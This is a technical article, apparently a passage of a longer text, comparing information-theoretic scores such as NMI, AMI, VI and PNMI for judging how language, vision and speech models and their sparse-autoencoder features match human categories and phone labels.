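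They do not fully explain why each score suits its task, but the formulas suggest a reason. The examples below assume that both members of a pair have the same I(U;U′), the information that two draws from one encoder share.

| Pair | I(U;U′), bits | Shared by the pair, bits | NMI | VI, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak channels with unrelated information | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two strong channels with similar information | 4 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 1 |
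| Two whole spaces, very similar | 12 | 11.5 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Two whole spaces, less similar | 12 | 10.5 | 0.88 | 3 |

VI puts the two unrelated weak channels closer together than the two strong ones because the weak channels carry little information. An algorithm that groups channels by VI could therefore group weak channels that have nothing in common. NMI corrects for the amount of information and ranks the strong pair as more similar, which is the ranking a researcher looking for recurring content would want.

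Whole latent spaces usually carry many bits, and the models may share most of them. When they do, NMI stays close to 1 and changes little, while VI directly measures the remaining difference. In the table, VI triples between the last two rows, but NMI falls by only 0.08. NMI also becomes unstable when a strong penalty has removed most of the information from a space, and VI does not.

The same instability can affect single channels, since a channel that transmits only 0.02 bits still passes the 0.01-bit cut-off. Grouping by NMI could also put a channel that carries only a little information about position together with one that encodes position precisely.

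## Language and vision models scored against human categories

To find out whether a language model or an image classifier groups things as people do, researchers usually cluster its activations and score the clusters with adjusted mutual information (AMI). The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model each item, such as a word or a photograph, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Reduce the activations to one vector per item. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher has to average several vectors or choose one.
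3. Run a clustering algorithm, usually set to return as many clusters as there are human categories.
4. Compute AMI between the clusters and the categories.

Only the last step uses information theory. The clustering step depends on distances, so stretching the representation space can change the result, even though NMI and VI are attractive partly because such changes don't affect them.

### Everyday categories in language models

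Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took their human categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical items are of categories such as birds, furniture and clothing. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues clustered the items by their representations in over 40 language models, using k-means with 100 random starting points, and averaged the scores over the three datasets. They first used the *input embeddings*, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its layers process the text. They then put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and clustered the activations at every layer.

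Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for the input embeddings and 0.55 at the best layer. Larger models did not generally do better. BERT-large scored 0.60 with 340 million parameters, while many of the others have billions. BERT is an *encoder*, which uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas most current language models use only the words before it. Encoders also did better among families with similar training data, but only one of the four families that could be matched this way, T5, has an encoder.

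AMI ignores differences within a category, such as people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. To test whether models capture these differences, Shani and colleagues correlated human typicality ratings with the similarity between each item's vector and that of its category's name. With input embeddings, the correlations were 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, depending on the dataset, and 0.12 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Word2Vec, an older and much simpler method that gives each word a single vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44. At the layer where BERT-large had its highest AMI, its correlations were only −0.12 to 0.15, so the layer that best separates the categories does not best rank their members by typicality.

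The human categories are also an imperfect standard. One of the three psychology studies was designed to show that categories have fuzzy boundaries, and another includes "bat" as an atypical bird. A model that groups bats with other mammals therefore scores lower. It gets no partial credit because AMI treats both the human categories and the model's clusters as hard partitions.

### Conflicting scores for input embeddings

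*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested eight language models on the same items and got a very different result for input embeddings. The input embeddings had AMI values between 0.06 and 0.12, averaging 0.10. At each model's best layer, the values were between 0.30 and 0.49, averaging 0.41. The difference matters because an AMI of 0.45 would mean that the input embeddings already contain most of the category structure found at the best layer, while an AMI of 0.10 would mean that most of it appears only as the layers process the word.

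The two studies differ in method. Bolik and colleagues clustered all the items together instead of one dataset at a time. They also used *k-medoids*, which resembles k-means but takes an actual item as the centre of each cluster, and they normalised AMI by the larger of the two entropies. The choice of normaliser cannot explain the gap, because mutual information never exceeds either entropy, so switching to the arithmetic mean could raise an AMI from 0.10 to at most 0.18.

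The clustering algorithm is an unlikely explanation too, because the k-means scores in an appendix to the paper by Shani and colleagues are just as low. Two of the models in that appendix also appear in the later study, although the versions of Mistral 7B may differ.

| Model | Shani and colleagues, input embeddings, three datasets | Bolik and colleagues, input embeddings | Bolik and colleagues, best layer |
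|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The appendix covers 33 models, and its highest AMI on any dataset is 0.29, so these scores cannot average 0.45. Bolik and colleagues describe their low scores as consistent with the earlier work, but they are consistent only with the appendix, not with the reported average. The appendix has the same values as the paper's first version, which studied only input embeddings, so the 0.45 may come from a later change in method that the appendix does not reflect.

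The appendix to Shani and colleagues' paper reports NMI values as low as −0.07, although ordinary NMI cannot be negative. They compared their clusters with random ones, so they may have subtracted the random score. Doing the same to AMI would change little, because random groupings already have an average AMI of about zero.

The published numbers therefore support a moderate match at the best layer, but the figure for input embeddings remains in doubt. It could plausibly be low because longer words often split into several tokens, and each token has the same input embedding in every word that contains it. The average of these embeddings may contain little information about the whole word, while later layers can take account of how the tokens combine.

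### Sets of active features

Bolik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a more interpretable description of the activations would match human categories better. They used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The study's dictionaries had about 16,000 to 262,000 features. Researchers can often attach a meaning to a single feature, so the features that a word activates might be closer to a human concept than the original activations.

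The similarity between two words was the number of features that both activate divided by the number that at least one activates. If one word activates 80 features, another activates 90 and they have 50 in common, the similarity is 50/120 = 0.42. K-medoids can cluster the words because it needs only the similarity of each pair, whereas k-means needs averages, which sets of features don't have.

At the best layer, the feature sets had AMI values between 0.22 and 0.47. The original activations of the same model scored higher in 31 of 35 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved Gemma 3 models and SAEs with roughly 60 to 150 active features. For every Gemma 3 model and dictionary size, these SAEs also scored higher than those with only 10 to 20 active features. Small sets may make the similarities too coarse, since two related words could share only one or two features. The feature sets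 matched human typicality ratings no better, with correlations around zero in most categories.

A second experiment suggests that the sets are unstable. Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, comparing, for example, "This is a shovel" with "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun switched off. If each feature stood for one property, "yellow" would add features and the shovel's features would stay active. In artificial data built from known features, however, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly produced sets that combined as expected.

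In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun, around 80% of these had values near zero just before the step that decides whether a feature is active, and few were strongly negative. A feature counts as missing whether it falls slightly below the threshold or the context strongly suppresses it. The category test used the same short sentence for every word, so adjectives cannot have lowered its scores. But it also recorded each feature only as active or inactive, which discards how strongly the word activated it.

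### Emotions in online comments

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, applied the procedure to whole comments instead of single words. They used 36,308 English Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". They asked seven open models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters to identify the emotion in each comment, and recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt.

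With 28 clusters, each model's highest AMI was between 0.171 and 0.213, always at a late layer. Two comments with different emotion labels from the same broad family, such as fear and nervousness, were in the same cluster about twice as often as two comments from different families.

Iyer and colleagues then varied the number of clusters from 2 to 35 and calculated the *silhouette*, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. It was highest with two clusters in all seven models. These largely separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78–84%, although neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit the division. The average vectors of the 28 labels were still spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, so the representation had more than one important direction.

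The dataset also groups its labels into seven families and four sentiments (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). For each set of labels, Iyer and colleagues found the smallest number of clusters that reached 95% of the highest AMI. They also trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations and tested the probes on held-out comments.

| Labels | Clusters needed for 95% of the highest AMI | Probe score (macro F1) |
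|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 13–17 | 0.36–0.40 |
| 7 families | 3–6 | 0.51–0.56 |
| 4 sentiments | 2–4 | 0.62–0.65 |

*F1* combines the share of a label's comments that the probe finds with how often the probe is right when it uses that label. *Macro* F1 is the average over labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right for 35% of the comments but have a macro F1 of only 0.02 on the 28 labels. The probes' scores of 0.36–0.40 are far from perfect, but they show that the activations contain much more detail about emotions than a split into positive and negative. The probes score higher on the broader labels partly because they have fewer options to confuse.

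The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters, had a macro F1 of 0.055 when Iyer and colleagues asked it to choose one label from the list of 28. A probe on its activations reached 0.376, about the same as probes on the larger models. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from about 25,000 labelled comments how the annotators used each label. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it writes.

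### Why a probe can find what clusters miss

K-means looks for the grouping that leaves items as close as possible to their cluster centres, so it tends to divide the data along the directions in which they vary most. A probe learns which directions predict a label, even if the data vary little along them.

Suppose that comments are spread evenly from −10 to 10 along one axis, which represents how pleasant they are. On a second axis, comments that express fear lie at −1 and those that express nervousness lie at 1, and the two labels are equally common at every level of pleasantness. A researcher asks k-means for two clusters:

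| Split into two clusters | Average squared distance from the cluster's centre |
|---|---|
| By pleasantness | 8.3 + 1 = 9.3 |
| By fear or nervousness | 33.3 + 0 = 33.3 |

K-means splits the comments by pleasantness, so the clusters share no information with the two labels and AMI is about 0. A linear probe on the second axis predicts every label correctly. If the researcher stretches the second axis tenfold, splitting by pleasantness leaves an average squared distance of 108.3, while splitting by label still leaves 33.3. K-means therefore splits by label and AMI rises to 1, although the information in the representation has not changed.

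A low AMI after clustering suggests that a distinction is not among the largest differences in the chosen representation, but it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the distinction. A linear probe's score is closer to a measure of usable information, since it depends on what a linear predictor can extract.

### Vision models and the objects in THINGS

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared vision models with people using THINGS, a set of images of 1,854 objects with 4.7 million human similarity judgements. For the clustering test, they kept 1,283 objects from 20 categories, such as animals, tools and vehicles. They clustered each model's final representations with Ward's method, which starts with every object in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that least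 increase the spread within clusters when combined.

The 27 models differed in how they had learned:

- Supervised models learned to predict human labels for photographs.
- Contrastive models learned without labels, for instance by giving altered copies of the same photograph similar representations.
- A masked autoencoder learned, also without labels, to fill in hidden parts of images.
- CLIP models learned to match images with their captions.
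- Some models learned without labels first and then trained on labels, while others had random weights and no training.

The contrastive models had much higher AMI than the untrained ones and came close to the supervised models. Further training on labels raised their scores only slightly. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that a model can form broad, human-like categories without any linguistic information. The masked autoencoder had a low AMI both before and after further training on labels. The low score after training is another reason not to equate a low AMI with missing knowledge, since learning to classify photographs should have given the model information about their categories. But Takahashi and colleagues tested only one masked autoencoder and did not control for differences in architecture and training data.

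A stricter test had an algorithm match the objects in a model's representation to those in the human one, using only the distances between objects within each representation. It matched around 20% of the objects correctly for the best CLIP models. For models trained without labels or captions, even the most favourable of the solutions it tried matched no more than 1.5%. When a match only had to fall in the right category, the most favourable solutions reached over 40% for most models trained with labels or captions. Among models trained without them, the contrastive ones reached about 25% and the masked autoencoder about 15%, which is roughly chance.

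AMI depends only on which objects are grouped together, so contrastive and supervised models can have similar AMI and still differ considerably in how they represent objects. Swapping the positions of a dog and a horse within an animal cluster, or moving the whole cluster to the other side of the space, can affect the matching test but does not change AMI.

### Choices that change the result

The method of reducing a text to one vector can matter more than the choice of model. Iyer and colleagues tested this on the smallest Llama model. With the activations at the last position of the prompt, its highest AMI with the 28 emotions was 0.171. Averaging over the tokens of the comment instead reduced it to 0.045. Showing the model the comment without asking about its emotion gave 0.106. The seven models differed by only about 0.04. The method may matter less for single words, because the average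 covers only a few tokens.

The clustering algorithm may also matter. Iyer and colleagues found that related emotions still tended to share a cluster when they changed the layer, the number of clusters or the starting point of k-means. When they switched to an algorithm that, like Ward's method, builds clusters by repeated merging, related emotions shared clusters more often than unrelated ones in only 35–93% of configurations, depending on the model. This test also used a different distance measure and a smaller, more balanced sample, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

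Setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories does not make the clusters match the categories. The emotion dataset has 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 that express grief. K-means can usually reduce its total squared distance more by splitting the neutral comments further than by giving grief its own cluster. This may partly explain why 13 to 17 clusters did nearly as well as 28 or more.

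The clustering step also affects a broader claim by Shani and colleagues, that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They scored groupings with

L = I(X;C) + D,

where I(X;C) is the information that the group C gives about the item X, and D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. A lower L means a more efficient grouping. The clusters from language models had lower values than the human categories.

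However, k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest D, and Shani and colleagues measured D for the human categories in the language model's own space. Suppose four words lie at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. K-means groups the first two and the last two, so D is 0.25. If people instead group 0 with 4 and 1 with 5, D is 4. Both groupings carry 1 bit, so L is 1.25 for k-means and 5 for the human categories. Any human grouping that differs from the best k-means solution is likely to have a higher L, even if it may be efficient in a person's mind. Measuring D in a space built from human similarity judgements, such as those in THINGS, would be a fairer test.

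L also adds bits to squared distances, so multiplying all the embeddings by ten would make D count a hundred times as much.

### Why AMI values from different label sets are not comparable

The language models scored about 0.4 to 0.55 on everyday categories and about 0.2 on emotions, but this does not mean that they represent emotions less than half as well. The same rate of error gives different scores with different numbers of labels. Suppose that all labels are equally common, that each has its own cluster, and that 80% of the items are in the right one, with the rest spread evenly over the others. With enough items for chance agreement to be negligible, the scores are:

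| Number of labels | AMI with 80% of items in the right cluster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.56 |
| 28 | 0.65 |

Even after correction for chance, the same AMI can therefore correspond to different accuracies, depending on the number of labels. In the same calculation, an AMI of 0.2 corresponds to about 40% of items in the right cluster with 28 labels, but about 76% with two. These percentages do not apply directly to the emotion data, because real labels are not equally common and real errors are not evenly spread.

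Iyer and colleagues therefore compare AMI values mainly within one set of labels, for example between layers or between models. To compare across the three sets, they use the number of clusters needed to come close to each set's highest score.

Label sets also differ in how consistently people can apply them. Fear and nervousness were among the three pairs of emotions that most often shared a cluster in every model, but annotators also agree relatively poorly on which comments express nervousness. The AMI between two people's labels for the same comments would indicate how high a model could reasonably score. Iyer and colleagues kept only one combined label per comment, so they could not compare the models' confusions with those of individual annotators.

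## Speech units and groups of sparse-autoencoder features

Speech researchers also cluster a network's activations and compare the clusters with human labels. The labels are usually *phones*, the individual sounds of speech, such as the "s" and the "a" in "sat". Researchers usually score the match with a one-sided version of NMI, which divides the mutual information by the entropy of the phones alone.

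### How HuBERT makes its own labels

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, introduced this score while training HuBERT, a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts. A text model can learn by predicting hidden words, but a raw recording has no ready-made list of sounds to predict. Hsu and colleagues therefore created labels by clustering:

1. Divide the recordings into short frames and describe each frame with 39 numbers that summarise its sound spectrum.
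2. Run k-means with 100 clusters. The number of a frame's cluster is its *unit*.
3. Hide stretches of audio and train a network to predict the units of the hidden frames from the surrounding sound.
4. Cluster the activations of this network's sixth layer into 500 new units, and train another network to predict those.

To find out whether the units corresponded to speech sounds, they used a speech recogniser to label every frame with a phone. They then calculated *phone-normalised mutual information* (PNMI):

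PNMI = I(phone; unit) / H(phone) = 1 − H(phone|unit) / H(phone).

PNMI is the share of the uncertainty about a frame's phone that knowing its unit removes. If PNMI is 0.7, knowing the unit leaves, on average, 30% of the original uncertainty.

Hsu and colleagues trained networks to predict several sets of units, then turned each network into a speech recogniser and measured its word error rate. This is the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

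| Source of the units | Number of units | PNMI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound spectrum | 50 | 0.227 | 18.7% |
| Sound spectrum | 100 | 0.243 | 17.9% |
| Sound spectrum | 500 | 0.276 | 18.4% |
| First network, layer 6 | 500 | 0.637 | 11.9% |
| Second network, layer 9 | 500 | 0.704 | 10.8% |
| Recogniser trained on transcripts | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.4% |

Units with a much higher PNMI were better training targets. But increasing the number of spectrum units from 100 to 500 raised PNMI without lowering the error rate, so a higher PNMI does not always mean better training targets.

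### Why subdividing units cannot lower PNMI

Suppose a recording has eight frames, four of "s" and four of "a", so the phones have 1 bit of entropy. One unit contains three frames of "s" and one of "a", and the other contains the reverse. Knowing the unit leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the phone, so PNMI is 0.19. Each unit is then split into two smaller units, one with two identical phones and one with an "s" and an "a". The unit now identifies the phone for half the frames and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for the rest, so PNMI rises to 0.50. If every frame has its own unit, PNMI is 1, although such units would be useless for a new recording.

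Splitting a unit cannot lower the score. Anyone who knows the smaller unit also knows which larger unit it came from, so H(phone|unit) cannot rise, and H(phone) stays the same. A two-sided score can fall after a split, because its denominator also includes the entropy of the units.

Running k-means again with more clusters redraws all the boundaries instead of splitting the old clusters, so PNMI could in principle fall. But when Hsu and colleagues went from 100 to 500 clusters in layer 6, PNMI rose from about 0.58 to 0.69. PNMI values are therefore only comparable between sets with the same number of units.

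### Phones, speakers and gender

Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, measured how closely units from HuBERT and an older model, CPC, correspond to the phone, the speaker and the speaker's gender. They used the *V-measure*, which is NMI with arithmetic-mean normalisation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Number of units | Phone | Speaker | Gender |
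|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 50 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| HuBERT | 200 | 46.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| HuBERT | 2,000 | 43.3 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| CPC | 100 | 48.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| CPC | 2,000 | 44.1 | 10.4 | 4.1 |

Sicherman and Adi concluded that the units correspond closely to phones and only weakly to speakers. They attributed the fall in the phone score at 2,000 units to redundancy, since the same phone can get different units depending on the sounds around it.

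The V-measure falls because the entropy of the units grows faster than the information they share with the phones. The larger set can still contain more information about phones. If the phone labels have 5 bits of entropy and all units are equally common, HuBERT's scores correspond to 2.9 shared bits with 200 units and 3.5 with 2,000, so PNMI would rise from 0.59 to 0.69.

The denominator also keeps the gender scores low, because gender has at most 1 bit of entropy while 2,000 units can have almost 11. CPC's score of 4.1 could correspond to as much as 0.25 bits, or a quarter of the information about gender. A sequence of units can also contain information about the speaker that single units lack. With HuBERT's 200 units, a small network given the whole sequence for an utterance identified the speaker 65% of the time, although the units' V-measure with the speaker was only 2.0.

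### Lower PNMI but better speech recognition

Huang, Meng and Ko (2023) found in *RepCodec* that units with a much lower PNMI can work better for speech recognition. They trained a small network to compress each frame's activations into one of 1,024 units and then reconstruct the activations from the sequence of units. Using activations from a large HuBERT model, they compared these units with 1,024 k-means clusters. The RepCodec units had a PNMI of 0.35, against 0.63 for k-means. Yet a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 4.0% with RepCodec units as input, 5.0% with k-means units and 2.8% with the original activations. PNMI and the word error rate both fell as RepCodec's training continued.

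Huang and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the results for HuBERT, because the units have different purposes. HuBERT's units are targets that a network learns to predict, whereas RepCodec's are the only information about the recording that the recogniser receives. The recogniser can combine several units, so no single unit has to identify a phone.

To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues calculated PNMI between sequences of units and sequences of phones:

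| Length of the sequence | PNMI, k-means | PNMI, RepCodec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.999 |

The explanation is plausible, but the longer sequences are weak evidence for it. With 1,024 units, there are about a trillion possible sequences of four, while the 100 hours of speech used to train the units contain only about 18 million frames. If most sequences occur only once, they determine the phones automatically, just as giving every frame its own unit does. RepCodec could score higher simply because its sequences repeat less often. The word error rate is better evidence because it comes from recordings outside the recogniser's training data.

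### PNMI in 2025 and 2026

PNMI is still a common score for speech tokenizers, which turn audio into units for language models. *PAST* (2025) uses it to measure phonetic information in a tokenizer's main set of units. *LM-SPT* (2025) adapts it to whole utterances by measuring how much information a sequence of units gives about which sentence the speaker said.

Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) made PNMI the measure of unit quality in *DiscoPhon*, a benchmark that covers twelve languages. They ask participants to submit exactly 256 units because using more units could in itself improve the match with phones. *SpidR* (2025), which introduced a newer speech model, also uses 256 units to compare layers. After further training on ten hours of each language, two versions of SpidR averaged a PNMI of about 0.64 to 0.65 on DiscoPhon's six test languages, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for two versions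 of HuBERT.

The benchmark also measures how well the units can produce a phone transcript. Before the further training, the two versions of SpidR had almost the same PNMI (0.59 and 0.58), but their phone error rates were 85% and 64%, respectively. PNMI counts frames without regard to their order, so a brief switch to the wrong unit in the middle of a sound lowers it only slightly. In a transcript, the same switch can add a phone the speaker never said, and such insertions were the most common type of error.

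PNMI also excludes everything in speech except phones. *Kanade* (2026) compares k-means units with its own tokenizer, both at 25 units per second. The k-means units gave a lower word error rate, 5.8% against 7.1%, but speech reconstructed from them followed the original pitch less closely, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.88. A model that needs to reproduce intonation may therefore need units other than those with the highest PNMI.

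*Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) reports the highest score for the first of the several units that the Mimi tokenizer assigns to each frame, but the others still score between about 0.55 and 0.67. If the scores of two units add up to more than 1, the units repeat some of the same information about phones. However, the measurements come from recordings of only two sentences, and Mimi has 2,048 possible units at each position, so chance agreement may have raised the scores.

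*GSLM2* (2026) tests how well quick scores predict the performance of language models trained on speech units. As the main guide, it recommends mean average precision over PNMI. Mean average precision is a word-level score that measures how well a representation can be used to find other recordings of the same word. PNMI is still useful for checking whether units match phones, but it is therefore a poor basis for choosing units for other purposes.

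Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026), in *Phoneme- and Word-Level Metrics Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Forced Alignment Evaluation*, reverse the usual comparison by keeping the clusters fixed and using them to judge software that marks where each phone begins and ends. Poorly placed boundaries give frames the wrong phone, which lowers the mutual information between phones and clusters. They divide this information by the geometric mean of the phone and cluster entropies. The resulting score approaches zero if an aligner labels nearly everything as one phone, whereas PNMI could rise because its denominator, H(phone), would shrink too. Across 85 languages, their own aligners averaged 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.09 for phones spaced evenly through the speech.

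### Do features that fire together point the same way?

Information scores can also compare two groupings of a model's own features. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Each feature has a direction, the vector it adds to the reconstructed activations when it fires. Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire on the same text also have similar directions.

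They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features fired in each block of 256 tokens. They grouped the features by how often they fired in the same blocks, and separately by the cosine similarity of their directions. They measured the agreement between the two groupings with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which suits this comparison because neither grouping is the ground truth.

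Li and colleagues tried five measures of firing together. The *phi coefficient* agreed best with the directions. It is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁₊ m₀₊ m₊₁ m₊₀),

where m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. The terms under the root are the totals for each feature being on or off. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split roughly into dialogue and short messages on one side and scientific papers on the other.

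The AMI of the real groups was 954 standard deviations above the average Li and colleagues got by randomly shuffling the labels of the direction-based groups. They also used logistic regression to predict a feature's firing group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they do not mean that the groupings are nearly the same. With 16,000 features, shuffled scores vary so little that even weak agreement is many standard deviations from zero. If each grouping had two equal groups, an AMI of only about 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance. The AMI itself better measures how closely firing and direction match.

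### Using NMI to build the groups

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use NMI to create a partition instead of judging one. They wanted to predict what a language model would learn from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. SAE features can describe how the responses differ, but a single behaviour may involve many narrow features. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped an SAE's roughly 65,000 features:

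1. For every text sample, record whether each feature fires at all.
2. For every pair of features, calculate the mutual information between their on/off patterns and divide it by the geometric mean of their entropies.
3. Keep the 1% of pairs with the highest NMI as weighted links in a graph.
4. Run the *Leiden* algorithm, a community detection method that looks for groups with unusually strong internal links.
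5. Discard groups with fewer than four features.

This left 814 groups. To score each group on each pair of responses, Bhalla and colleagues counted the features that fired noticeably often only in the preferred response, subtracted the number that did so only in the rejected one, and divided by the size of the group. They also sorted about 247,000 response pairs into 512 topics, using the groups that were active in either response. They could then look for topics in which a group scored higher than it did elsewhere.

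Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on the data and comparing its responses before and after. The predicted changes in the feature groups accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). They also found examples in the data that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. They then tried to prevent unwanted changes, for instance by adjusting the training reward or removing examples.

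The R² supports the procedure as a whole, but it does not show that NMI is the best way to group features. High NMI within a group does not show this either, because the algorithm grouped features that were strongly linked. Repeating the analysis with groups built from the phi coefficient or from feature directions would be a direct test.

NMI also differs from the phi coefficient in not showing whether two features fire together more or less often than expected by chance. The table shows the NMI between two features that fire equally often.

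| Share of samples in which each feature fires | NMI if they always fire together | NMI if they never fire together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.034 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.002 |

NMI could link two common features when one tends to fire only where the other doesn't. This hardly matters for rare features, because their failure to fire together gives little information. The method may also fail to group some features that belong to one concept. Bhalla and colleagues mention that an SAE might have separate features for bold text in Markdown and in LaTeX. If these rarely occur in the same sample, their firing patterns will not link them.

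### Matching features across models

In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) use NMI to match features from different models. They compress each model's text embeddings (vectors that represent whole documents) into short codes, typically of 16 on/off bits. The numbering of the bits is arbitrary, so bit 3 in one model's code may correspond to bit 11 in another's. Iacus and Qi choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total NMI and record separately whether matched bits tend to be on together or one tends to be on when the other is off. A bit that is on for sports articles can therefore match one that is off for them.

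Iacus and Qi instead group bits within a single code by linking only pairs that are on together more often than chance would produce. In a 16-bit code for 127,600 news articles, 43 of the 120 pairs met this criterion. The Leiden algorithm divided the bits into the same three groups from 20 random starting points. Those runs all used the same code, so they show that the grouping step is stable, not that retraining the encoder would produce the same bits.
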